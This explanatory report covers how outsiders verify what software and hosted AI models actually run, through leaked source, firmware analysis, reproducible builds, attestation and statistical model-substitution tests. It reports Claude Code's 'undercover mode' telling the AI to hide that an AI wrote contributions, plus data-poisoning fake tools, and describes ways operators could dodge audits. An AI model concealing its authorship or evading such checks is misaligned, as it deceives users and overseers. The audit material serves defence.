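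The release also seems to have been hasty. An engineer, Elliot Arledge, tried to run the tests that came with the code and got more than 190 errors before any test started. The company's internal build system tolerated a mistake that the public one did not. After Arledge fixed the mistake, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed, and he attributed all 28 failures to faults that the broken build had hidden. Gergely, who reported this in his newsletter, expected the company to fix such problems later.

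SpaceXAI said it was offering "complete user privacy", with the source published, old data deleted and retention off by default. Users can get fairly close to this by compiling the client and connecting it to a model on their own machine, so that requests to the model need not leave that machine. Appwrite warns that plugins, outside tools and commands may still use the network. People who use SpaceXAI's own model still have to send it their files.

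### Claude Code's source map

Anthropic distributed its coding assistant, Claude Code, as minified JavaScript. On 31 March 2026 a release also included a source map, a file that developers use to trace faults in minified code back to the original lines. This one allowed readers to recover about 512,000 lines of the original source, including names and comments. People copied the source thousands of times within days.

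Anthropic called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", as quoted in ModemGuides' *Claude Code Leak* (2026). The company sent copyright notices to GitHub, which took down thousands of copies. These included some projects that contained only material Anthropic had published itself, and the company withdrew most of the notices, saying that it had not meant to reach so far. By then the code was on too many machines for anyone to recall it. (One reader of Slashdot later remembered the episode as Anthropic having made Claude Code open source, but a leak gives nobody a licence.)

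Readers found several functions that Anthropic had not advertised. ModemGuides lists code that detected signs of frustration in what users typed. Another function could add descriptions of fake tools to spoil the data of competitors who recorded Claude's behaviour to train their own models. When Claude Code worked on public open-source projects, it had instructions from an "undercover mode" not to mention Anthropic's internal names in its contributions or disclose that an AI was doing the work.

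A reader of minified code could have found some of this earlier, since the logic and much of the text are there too. The source map mainly made the search faster and the purpose of each function clearer. It also contained more than the product did, which creates a risk of false accusations. *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight*, an analysis on a personal website, counted 89 switches that take effect when Anthropic builds the program. If a switch is off, its function is left out of the version that customers receive. The analysis estimates that 30 to 40% of the functions in the source were left out of the public program this way. Nobody seems to have checked these figures independently. Before claiming that the product does something, an auditor has to find the function in the program that users installed.

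The same analysis found more than 500 settings that Anthropic could change from its servers while the program was in use. Readers of the leaked code, like readers of Grok Build's source, could see what each setting would do if the company switched it on, but not which users had it switched on.

The leak contained nothing about the model's internals or what Anthropic does with conversations after receiving them. For example, readers could see that the client requested fake tools, but not how the server handled the request.

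### Volkswagen's engine software

The best-known case of outsiders finding a deliberate deception in a binary is Volkswagen's emissions software. Volkswagen sold diesel cars as meeting the legal limits on nitrogen oxides, which they did in official tests. Road measurements in 2014 found emissions many times higher, and the company admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat. The road measurements had already refuted the emissions claim, but analysis of the binaries showed how the cheating worked and how many versions of the software contained it.

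Contag, Li, Pawlowski and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, analysed the firmware, the program inside the engine's control computer. They had no source code, but they did have technical documents from Bosch, which made the computers. In an official test, a car on rollers follows a fixed schedule of speeds, so anyone who knows the schedule can calculate how far the car should have travelled at each moment. The firmware contained pairs of curves giving a lower and an upper limit for this distance. At time *t* it checked whether the distance *d* met the condition

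lower(*t*) ≤ *d*(*t*) ≤ upper(*t*)

If a test schedule has a car cover about 1 kilometre in the first three minutes (an invented figure), a car that has gone 2 kilometres in that time can't be taking that test. Once the car was outside the limits for every known test, the software could switch to settings that produced more pollution.

Reading one copy of the firmware by hand was slow, so Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched for this check automatically. They ran it on about 900 versions of the firmware and found a potential cheating function in more than 400, spanning eight years. In a Fiat Chrysler car, they also found a different function that relied on the time since the engine started. Official tests are short, so a car running for longer is probably on the road.

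The word "potential" is there because code can be present but kept inactive by its settings, as Grok Build's upload code was after 13 July. But Volkswagen's settings were stored in the firmware with the code, so the researchers could read both. If the cars had fetched their settings from a server, as Grok Build does, the same analysis could have shown only that the company was able to cheat.

### Language models as decompilers

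Few auditors have the skill or time for work like that of Contag and colleagues. Language models may change this, because turning machine code into readable code is a kind of translation, and developers can produce large numbers of training examples by compiling public source code. For *LLM4Decompile*, Tan, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained models this way, then recompiled the models' output and checked whether it passed the original program's tests. On two sets of short functions, their models succeeded more than twice as often as Ghidra or GPT-4o.

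General-purpose models have become much better at programming since then, and people now use them on real binaries. Within a couple of days of the publication of cereblab's study, a user called Dhravya had Claude Code examine the Grok Build binary and posted the results in a comment under the study. Dhravya confirmed that the binary contained the code for uploading projects, and produced a table of three separate controls: the program's /privacy command, the server's upload setting, and the block in the configuration file. This is only an anecdote, with no record of the time saved or of any mistakes in the results.

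Dhravya couldn't tell from the binary whether the /privacy command changed the server's setting. cereblab recorded the traffic again and found that the command affected how long the company kept data but did not block what the client sent. Checks like this become more important when a model decompiles the program, because it can write clean, plausible code that differs from what the machine executes. An auditor can catch such errors by recompiling the code, as Tan and colleagues did, or by running the original program and checking whether it behaves as predicted.

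### Apple's image-matching model

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud against a database of known child sexual abuse images. A model called NeuralHash would reduce each photo to 96 bits, called a hash. Ordinary hashes change completely if a single pixel changes. NeuralHash was supposed to produce the same hash for a photo and a resized or compressed copy, and different hashes for different photos.

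A developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found that the model was already on people's phones, under a disguised name in a version of iOS released the previous December. Ygvar published instructions for extracting it and converting it to a common format, which let people run it on their own computers. They could then see how it worked. A neural network turns the picture into a list of 128 numbers, **x**. The program multiplies this list by a fixed table with 96 rows, and each row **r** gives one bit of the hash:

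bit = 1 if **r** · **x** ≥ 0, otherwise 0

Many different lists of numbers produce the same 96 bits, because only the sign of each result counts. Anyone with the network can use a gradient search to adjust a picture until its hash matches a chosen target. Within hours of Ygvar's post, the researcher Cory Cornelius published a grey, blotchy image with the same hash as a photo of a dog. Others soon released a tool for producing such collisions.

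Brad Dwyer, of the software company Roboflow, looked for collisions that nobody had designed. Among roughly 1.4 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard research collection, he found two pairs of different pictures with identical hashes. One pair showed a nail and a ski. The collection contains about a trillion possible pairs, and if the 96 bits in each hash were random, the chance of even one match would be around 1 in 80,000 trillion. The bits aren't random, because similar pictures are meant to have similar hashes, and a nail and a ski are both long thin objects on a plain background.

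Apple told the news site Motherboard that the extracted model was a generic version, not the final one it would use for iCloud. It also said that an account would need about 30 matches before anyone at Apple looked at it, that a second, different hash on Apple's servers would check the matches, and that a person would then review the images. Someone trying to frame an innocent user would also need the hash of an image in the database, and Apple planned to encrypt the database before putting it on phones.

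Apple's reply was reasonable as an answer to people who claimed that the collisions would send the police to innocent users. The collisions proved that an attacker with the model could fool that version of it, which Apple's safeguards were supposed to allow for, but they could not show how often the complete system would falsely accuse someone. However, Apple had told the public that researchers could inspect NeuralHash because it was part of the phone's software, and its reply meant that the version they had inspected was not the one that mattered. The second hash would have run only on Apple's servers, so nobody outside Apple could have extracted it. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

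## How can an outsider check that the published code is the code that runs?

Apple could dismiss the tests of NeuralHash because nobody outside the company knew which version it would deploy. British reviewers had a similar problem with Huawei's equipment. X still hasn't reported the outside check that Musk promised.

A company compiles its source code into a binary, which a machine then loads and runs. Both steps can go wrong. The company may compile source that differs from what it published, or someone may tamper with the build tools. The machine may load a different binary, or load the right one with settings that change what it does.

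### Rebuilding a program from its source

Auditors compare files by their cryptographic hashes. Unlike NeuralHash's hashes, these are meant to differ after even the smallest change to a file. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two people can confirm that they have the same binary by comparing those 64 characters.

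To check a binary against its source, an auditor compiles the source and compares the hashes of the two binaries. With many programs, the hashes differ even when everyone is honest. The compiler may write the date or the name of its working folder into the binary. The same program compiled on different days can then have different hashes, and the auditor can't tell from the hashes whether the difference is a date or a backdoor.

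A reproducible build removes these accidental differences. The developer publishes the exact versions of the compiler and libraries, sets the date to a fixed value and makes the tools process files in a fixed order, so that anyone who follows the instructions gets an identical binary. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, names three versions of Linux (Debian, Tails and NixOS) among the projects that have put substantial effort into this. Their developers worried that a hacker who took over a build server could add code that isn't in the source. The only part an auditor can't reproduce is the developer's digital signature, which requires a secret key, so auditors set it aside before comparing the binaries.

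If several unconnected people rebuild a program and publish its hash, most users can check their own copy by comparing hashes, without compiling anything. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, since an auditor who rebuilt the program may have used a slightly different compiler. The auditor can compare the two binaries piece by piece and look for an explanation of each difference.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

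Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a way to defeat such checks in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a program, and people usually compile a new version with the old one.

Suppose an attacker alters a compiler in two ways. When it compiles the system's login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both alterations to the result. The attacker compiles this version once, installs the binary and restores the original source. A reader will find nothing wrong in the source of the login program or the compiler, but the compiler's binary still contains both alterations and passes them on to every later version. If all the auditors use that compiler, they will get the same backdoored login program, and their hashes will match.

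David A. Wheeler published an answer in 2005 and developed it in his doctoral thesis of 2009. It needs a second compiler, written by other people. Call the suspect compiler's source S, its binary A, and the second compiler T. The auditor first compiles S with T to get a new binary, B, and then compiles S with B to get C:

B = T(S)

C = B(S)

Let A be the compiler being checked, S its published source code, and T a second compiler. Compiling S with T produces B, and compiling S with B produces C. B's machine code differs from A's because T translates differently. But if A was built faithfully from S, A and B behave the same way and should produce the same output when they compile S. A would reproduce itself when it compiles S, so C should be identical to A, bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's trick, T will not have put the trick into B, and C will differ from A.

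The auditor doesn't have to trust T completely. The test would miss the trick only if T also inserted it when compiling S, which is unlikely if unconnected people wrote the two compilers. Wheeler tested GCC, the standard free C compiler, using an Intel compiler as T. The method requires compilers that give the same output every time, so it depends on reproducible builds.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

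XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems include. On 29 March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, announced that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor. He found it while investigating why SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. On some systems, the backdoor would have let someone with the right secret key run commands through the SSH server.

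A contributor using the name Jia Tan had worked on the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers. The harmful machine code was in the public repository, hidden in compressed files that appeared to be test data. But the altered build script that unpacked this code and inserted it into the program was only in the release archives, the bundles that Linux distributions download and compile. Release archives often include automatically generated scripts that aren't in the repository, so an extra one did not look odd.

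Reading every line of source in the repository would not have revealed the script. A reproducible build from the release archive wouldn't have helped either, because everyone would have built the same backdoored binary. Comparing the archive with the repository, and regenerating the scripts instead of accepting the supplied ones, would have exposed the difference. An auditor who says that a binary matches "the source" therefore needs to specify whether that means the repository or the release archive.

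### Identifying the software on a distant server

People who use a server never receive its binary, so they cannot hash it. Remote attestation gives them a statement, signed by a chip in the server, that identifies the software the server has loaded.

In a typical design, each program hashes the next one before starting it, and the chip combines that hash with a stored value:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

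Software can add to the stored value but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program that loads late can't erase the record of what loaded before it. The chip signs the resulting value, called a measurement, with a private key that is supposed never to leave the chip. A certificate from the manufacturer lets anyone confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

The user's device must also check that the signed statement is new and comes from the server it is connected to. The device can send a random number for the chip to include in the statement, which stops anyone from replaying an old statement. The statement identifies the server's encryption key, and the device encrypts its request with that key.

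A measurement is only a number, so the device needs a list of acceptable measurements. If the company kept this list private, it could approve honest software for auditors and spying software for one journalist's phone. A transparency log makes the list public and later changes to it detectable. The operator of a typical log hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until one hash remains. Altering an old entry would change this final hash, so anyone who had saved the earlier one could notice. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that it contains a particular entry. Outsiders also have to compare final hashes with each other, because a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people.

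### One request to Private Cloud Compute

Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) service around these two techniques. A request from an iPhone involves the following steps:

1. Apple builds a release of the server software and adds its measurements to a public, append-only log. It promises to publish the software images within 90 days, or once the relevant software updates are available if that is sooner.
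2. A server starts up. It runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine. Its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, protects the decryption keys from copying.
3. The phone asks for a server. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address, and Apple's load balancer suggests a few servers that are likely to be free.
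4. The phone checks the servers' certificates and compares their signed measurements with the log. It encrypts the key to its request only for servers whose measurements match a logged release.
5. A matching server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data. Every restart also replaces the key to the server's data storage, which makes anything left there unreadable.

Suppose an Apple employee installed a version of the server software that kept a copy of every prompt. Its measurement would not match any entry in the log, so phones would not send it any data. Apple could add that version to the log so that phones would accept it, but the entry would be permanent, and Apple would have to publish the software for researchers to examine or visibly break its promise. During the 90 days before publication, phones might still be using software that no outsider had been able to examine.

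Outsiders can link a PCC server to the binary it runs, but they can't confirm that the binary was built from the published source, because PCC lacks reproducible builds. To find out what a server does, they have to analyse the binary.

Users can see which requests their iPhone sent to PCC. Lebanon24's *للتحقق من مستوى الخصوصية.. إعداد في آيفون يكشف البيانات المرسلة إلى سحابة* explains how to export a report covering the last 15 minutes or 7 days. The report is empty if the phone sent nothing to PCC in that period.

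Nobody can tell from a phone whether someone has opened a server and altered its hardware. Apple says it photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each server and activating a tamper switch, and that an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre. Researchers can't repeat these checks remotely. *SOC 3* (2026), a public assurance report from the accounting firm Ernst & Young, covers Apple's controls over its system for provisioning Private Cloud Compute (PCC) from May 2025 to April 2026.

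### What the research environment adds

Apple's Virtual Research Environment lets researchers who don't have one of its servers run the server software on a Mac, in a virtual machine (a simulated computer). Most of the software is identical to what the servers run, but Apple adapted the kernel and the start-up process to work in the simulation. Researchers can check that the log is consistent, download the binaries for each release, and then modify a release and watch how it behaves.

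Drinor Selmanaj used this environment to find the path traversal flaw for which Apple paid him $150,000. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), his own account, explains that the flaw was in darwin-init, the first ordinary program to run when a server starts. It downloads and unpacks the rest of the system, but it didn't check the file names inside certain types of archive. A name with enough copies of "../", which means "go up one folder", could place a file almost anywhere on the server.

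Two other checks could have stopped the attack, but the function meant to validate the configuration was empty in the published source. Listing a hash for each package in the configuration was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave the hashes out. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, an attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network, and Apple fixed it in release 5E290.3.

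A server with this fault would have passed the phone's check, because the faulty program was in the software Apple had published and logged. The check can show which release a server is running, but not whether that release is safe. Selmanaj could assess its safety because he had the software and somewhere to run it.

### PCC on Google's servers

PCC became harder to assess when Apple extended it to Google's servers, which have Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that the full set of protections was not in place at the announcement on 8 June 2026, and that Apple planned to add it gradually during the beta test. In July, Apple added a prompt asking for users' consent before it sends their data to Google's servers, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI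 features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026).

Apple released iOS 27, with its new Siri assistant, on 14 September (Mynavi News' *「iOS 27」「iPadOS 27」提供開始、126件の脆弱性を修正*, 2026). An auditor would want to confirm from the log and the binaries that the promised protections had arrived by then, instead of relying on the June announcement. Apple also promised to publish an updated security guide and details of its research programme before the end of the year.

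Outsiders may end up with more to inspect than before, in some respects. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write for Google that Google and Apple have built an open-source host stack, the software underneath the virtual machines, so that others can examine it. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. It requires attestation based on security hardware from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data if an attacker took them over.

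### An audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them, but a language model has to read a conversation to summarise it. Meta's system for this, Private Processing, runs the model in virtual machines whose memory the processor encrypts, so that Meta's staff can't see their contents. The WhatsApp app checks the virtual machines' attestation, and Meta has to register approved software in a public ledger kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.

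Before the launch, Meta hired Trail of Bits, which had earlier reviewed PCC's design, to examine the system. Six consultants worked on the review in February 2025, with full access to the source code, the documentation and the machines. Their report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), confirms that the app refuses to connect to machines that show signs of tampering. The team found no sign that Meta could read users' data during processing on the server, or that the system kept the data afterwards. But they found 28 problems and rated eight of them high-severity.

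In one of these cases, the system loaded a configuration file after the chip took its measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how a malicious insider at Meta could have added a setting called LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load extra code when a program starts. That code could have copied every message to a secret server. The measurement would still have been correct, and the app would have accepted the machine. Like Grok Build's server switch, this setting could change what a program did without changing the program. Meta now restricts the characters allowed in such settings and rejects dangerous settings like LD_PRELOAD.

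The signed statement also contained no random number from the user's device. An attacker who broke into one machine once could therefore have saved its statement and encryption keys, set up a fake server elsewhere, and presented the same statement to users indefinitely. Meta fixed this by tying each statement to a particular connection.

Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and explained why. Hess and colleagues noted that outsiders can't rebuild the virtual machines' software from public source, so the public would find it difficult to verify the whole system. They recommended publishing source code wherever possible, because it helps researchers understand what the software is meant to do even when they can't reproduce the binary. They also urged Meta to commit to a maximum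 delay between logging a release and publishing it, as Apple has done with its 90-day limit.

An outsider who only watched attestations succeed would have missed both the LD_PRELOAD and replay faults. The LD_PRELOAD fault was in how the system started, which the consultants could examine directly. Their findings cover the system as it was in early 2025, plus later checks of the fixes. The consultants did not test physical attacks or review the AMD and NVIDIA firmware.

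### Trusting the chip

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it, so users of Apple's own servers have to trust that Apple hasn't built a way to sign false measurements.

Buying chips from another company reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, because those chips and their firmware have flaws too. Intel's TDX isolates virtual machines on PCC's Google servers. When Google reviewed TDX version 1.5, it found one flaw that let the host software fully compromise a protected machine, and four others that could leak confidential memory from the module that enforces the protection. Google had the source code and Intel's help, which few auditors would get.

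Physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025 a team mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on servers with recent DDR5 memory. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they put a device between the processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The same data at the same address always encrypted to the same result, and these repetitions let the team recover secret keys. These included keys that Intel's attestation relies on, so the team could forge statements that an unprotected machine was protected. They also showed how forged attestations could defeat NVIDIA's protection for AI workloads.

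Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for customers who mainly fear hackers breaking in over the internet. It is less reassuring for users of a hosted AI service, because they want protection from the company that runs the servers, and its staff can reach the memory.

An attacker might not need to enter the data centre. If a client accepts an attestation from any genuine chip, the attacker can buy one, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate the service. Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp's system did not tie attestations to Meta's own machines. Meta has since published the identities of its authorised machines in external logs.

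Apple's hardware ledger guards against the same attack, and its requirement for two vendors should stop an attacker who has only Intel's keys. Apple hasn't said which vendors it pairs for each component. If the second is Google, with its Titan chip, the arrangement is a strong obstacle to a thief but a weaker one to Google, which would control the Titan chips and have physical access to the Intel ones. Apple also tries to limit the damage from a compromised server by letting each server decrypt only a small share of requests and by hiding users' identities from the load balancer.

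Some critics of the technology still want companies to use it. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog, describes new vulnerabilities every year and attestation infrastructure that doesn't work at scale, but it praises Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) for publishing every production build. Attestation makes it much harder for most people to change the running code secretly. Users of an ordinary cloud service have no comparable check.

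### Could anyone rebuild a model?

Attestation can show that a server loaded a particular file of weights, but not what data went into them. Huynh and Hardouin explain why publishing the code and data doesn't prove this either in *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling*. An outsider who repeats the training will probably get different weights, partly because training involves random choices and graphics chips don't always do arithmetic in the same order. The order matters because computers round their results. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences can add up over a long training run.

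Cost is the other obstacle. Huynh and Hardouin cite an estimate of $5 million to repeat the training of Llama 65B, a model far smaller than today's largest. A cheaper method is to have the developer supply checkpoints from the training run, so that an auditor can repeat short stretches between them and see whether the results are close. Alternatively, a security chip could record the code and data during training and sign a certificate for the resulting weights. (Huynh and Hardouin wrote for Mithril Security, which was developing a tool of this kind.)

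Hatta's 2026 paper proposes extending reproducible builds to advanced AI, defined as systems that can improve or copy themselves. The proposal has seven requirements. Developers would list every input, including the exact training data, and make training repeatable, or state how much numerical difference they allow and how to test it. They would also record the software tools and hardware they used, and independent bodies would rerun the process and publish hashes of the results. A system that modified itself would keep a signed log of each change, and its changes would have to leave later versions checkable. Finally, the whole process should be affordable.

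Hatta calls preserving checks when an AI system modifies itself an open research problem, and accepts that most developers can't reasonably be expected to reproduce a trillion-parameter model at 2026 prices. The paper suggests starting with small models for particular fields and letting auditors rebuild only samples of a larger training run. As evidence that repeatability is possible in principle, it cites a team that exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model, though none was a giant language model.

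Requiring the exact training data raises the copyright and privacy problems that led the Open Source Initiative to accept a description of the data instead. If someone had poisoned the data, a perfect rebuild would reproduce the effects of the poisoning. The auditor would have the advantage of knowing which data to search, but would still have to find the poisoned part.

Making a finished model give repeatable answers is easier than making its training repeatable. A server normally processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order of the arithmetic, so the same prompt can get different replies at different times even when random sampling is turned off. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that group size no longer mattered. An 8-billion-parameter model then gave identical output in 1,000 repeated runs. Hatta reports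 a slowdown of about 61.5%, which another team, SGLang, later reduced to about 34%.

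## How can an outsider check which model is answering?

An auditor who downloads a model's weights may find that their copy refuses dangerous requests, but the copy on a hosted service operator's servers can differ, even if it has the same name. The operator may run an older release or one it has fine-tuned. It may store each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 (quantization), which saves memory but slightly changes the answers. It may add a system prompt, or filters that block some requests and replies. It may also send some requests to one model and the rest to another (routing).

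An operator may swap models because a smaller one costs less to run, or because its servers are busy and another model is free (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*). A safety evaluation applies to the service only if the service runs the evaluated model with the same prompt and filters.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 resellers in use across 187 academic papers and tested three closely. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but about 37% through the resellers. On safety tests, some resellers' models looked less harmful than the official ones, and others had harmfulness scores nearly twice as high. A researcher who tested Gemini's safety through one of these resellers might have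 published results about a different model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 24 of the resellers' services with fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, and 11 failed. They treat the failures as evidence of substitution, not proof, because fingerprinting is probabilistic.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Asking a service which model it runs is not much use. Cai and colleagues used a system prompt to tell three models that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models usually repeated the claim. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing at telling a model from its quantized version.

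Statistical tests work better. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the auditor has to compare collections of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts several times to the service and to a reference copy of the weights. They measure the similarity of two answers to a prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word), and then calculate

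distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If the same model produced both groups of answers, an answer resembles those in the other group as much as those in its own, and the distance between the groups is close to zero.

Suppose the reference model answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the service answers "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The answers within each group share two words, and answers from different groups share half a word on average, so the distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. To find out whether chance could produce a 3, the auditor shuffles the four answers into new pairs and recalculates. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways, which give distances of 3, 0 and −3. A random grouping would therefore match the real distance one time in three, so four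 answers are too few to tell whether the models differ. With hundreds of answers, the auditor can shuffle them a thousand times and conclude that the models differ if the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

Gao and colleagues used 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia and collected an average of 10 continuations of each from both the API and the reference model. With samples of that size, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantization or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It also had a better than even chance of detecting light fine-tuning on programming examples, although the prompts had nothing to do with programming. This is encouraging for safety auditors, because fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals may well change its answers on harmless subjects too.

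In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, though the test can't tell what caused the difference. Every service from Together AI passed. (Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded that company. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

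### Mixed answers and hidden prompts

An operator can weaken the test by using the substitute for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that when a quantized model wrote 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance. The operator may also recognise the audit, since few customers ask for the same fragment of Wikipedia ten times. A dishonest operator could then send the auditor's requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one.

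*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the service each question only once. The auditor has the reference model answer the same question many times, then ranks the service's answer among these by how unexpected its words are to the reference model. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Over many questions, its ranks should spread evenly, whereas a different model's ranks tend to bunch together. Because the questions can be ordinary ones and are not repeated, the operator has little sign that an audit is under way.

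Both tests can raise false alarms about honest operators. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, took five models, left their weights unchanged and added a system prompt. They then counted how many of the five each test reported as a different model:

| Added system prompt | Gao and colleagues' test | Zhu and colleagues' test | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 |
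| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Changes like these are common. Wang and colleagues counted tokens for 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, and found that 44% of the services departed from the model's official prompt format.

One test ignores the wording of answers. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which one it picks. Models acquire stable preferences in training, and a short system prompt seldom changes them. The test distinguished all 630 possible pairs of 36 models. Like some others, it is less reliable when a provider sends only some requests to a substitute model. When GPT-5.4-mini stood in for GPT-5.4, the test missed the substitution once the genuine model answered 40% of requests.

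The rejections in the table are mistakes if the auditor only wants to know whether someone swapped the weights. But a hidden system prompt can make a model less safe, and a test designed to ignore such prompts could pass a service whose operator has told the model to comply with everything. Zhu and colleagues want their test to catch such hidden prompts. A safety auditor would benefit from running both kinds of test.

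*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for partial substitution that tolerates differences caused by legitimate settings. An operator's settings tend to shift all the answers a little, whereas a substitute model writes some answers that are very improbable under the claimed model. The test corrects for the overall shift, then counts the answers whose surprisal, a measure of that improbability, is still more than three standard deviations above the expected value. The auditor sets the alarm threshold by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

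When the company adapted the two earlier tests to tolerate the same configurations, neither ever caught a 10% substitution with 200 requests. The new test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. It failed completely, even with 400 requests, in one setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. That swap could be dangerous if the newer release had fixed a safety problem.

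A test of 200 requests cannot reliably catch very rare substitution. If an operator sends 1 request in 1,000 to another model, the sample will contain none of that model's answers about 82% of the time. An operator could also give the substitute only to certain customers, and the auditor's account might never receive it.

### When nobody outside has the weights

The tests by Zhu and colleagues and TokenRhythm require the claimed model's weights, which developers of closed models keep secret. An auditor checking a reseller can instead use the developer's official service as the reference. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask about obscure facts at the edge of the model's knowledge. They keep the questions that the official model answers consistently, whether right or wrong. A repeated mistake is useful because another model is less likely to make the same one.

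In controlled trials, the method caught all 155 substitutions that could have saved an operator money or trouble, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Outside those trials, it flagged 7 of 28 resellers' services. Checking a service that claims to sell GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents, excluding the preparation of the questions. Fang and colleagues don't claim that the method is secure against an operator who can recognise every test question.

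This method can't show whether the official service is running the model that its developer evaluated, because it uses that service as the reference. If OpenAI replaced the model behind its own service, the reference would change too. Auditors can save answers and repeat the questions later, as Gao and colleagues suggest. Different answers would show that something had changed, but the first set might already have come from a different model from the one in the safety report.

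### Why one model gives different answers

If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, auditors could run the reference weights and compare the answer with the service's word for word, without needing statistics. Cai and colleagues tried this with random sampling turned off, but the output of commercial services never exactly matched that of their local copy on 100 prompts.

The same model can answer the same prompt differently mainly because the server processes requests in groups of varying size, according to the Thinking Machines Lab post quoted by Willison (2025). *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When there are few requests, the graphics chip splits the sum between two of its processing units and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). When there are many, each unit handles a whole sum and computes ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. The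 two orders can give slightly different results because of rounding. If two words are almost equally likely to come next, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be quite different.

Deterministic inference keeps that order fixed. The serving program SGLang has offered it since September 2025 (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). Zhao and colleagues report that the usual method can cut a server's output by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single customer who asks for a repeatable answer can slow down everyone whose requests are in the same group. In one example, output fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why operators have mostly confined the technique to debugging and verification. Zhao and colleagues reduce the slowdown by filling each group up to a fixed size with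 dummy requests. In one test, a step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the usual deterministic method and 32.6 with theirs.

Repeatable answers would make audits much more sensitive, because a single mismatch would need an explanation. If an operator uses a substitute model for a random 1% of its answers, and those answers differ from the genuine model's, replaying about 300 answers gives a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. The lowest substitution rate in TokenRhythm's experiments was 5%.

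To reproduce an answer, the auditor would need the weights, the random seed for that answer and a matching set-up. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical answers only when the hardware, the software and the division of the model among chips are the same. *Vosti* (2026) adds that keeping the arithmetic the same isn't enough if the software that schedules requests and stores intermediate results supplies different inputs. Few operators publish these details.

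### Proving an answer without showing the weights

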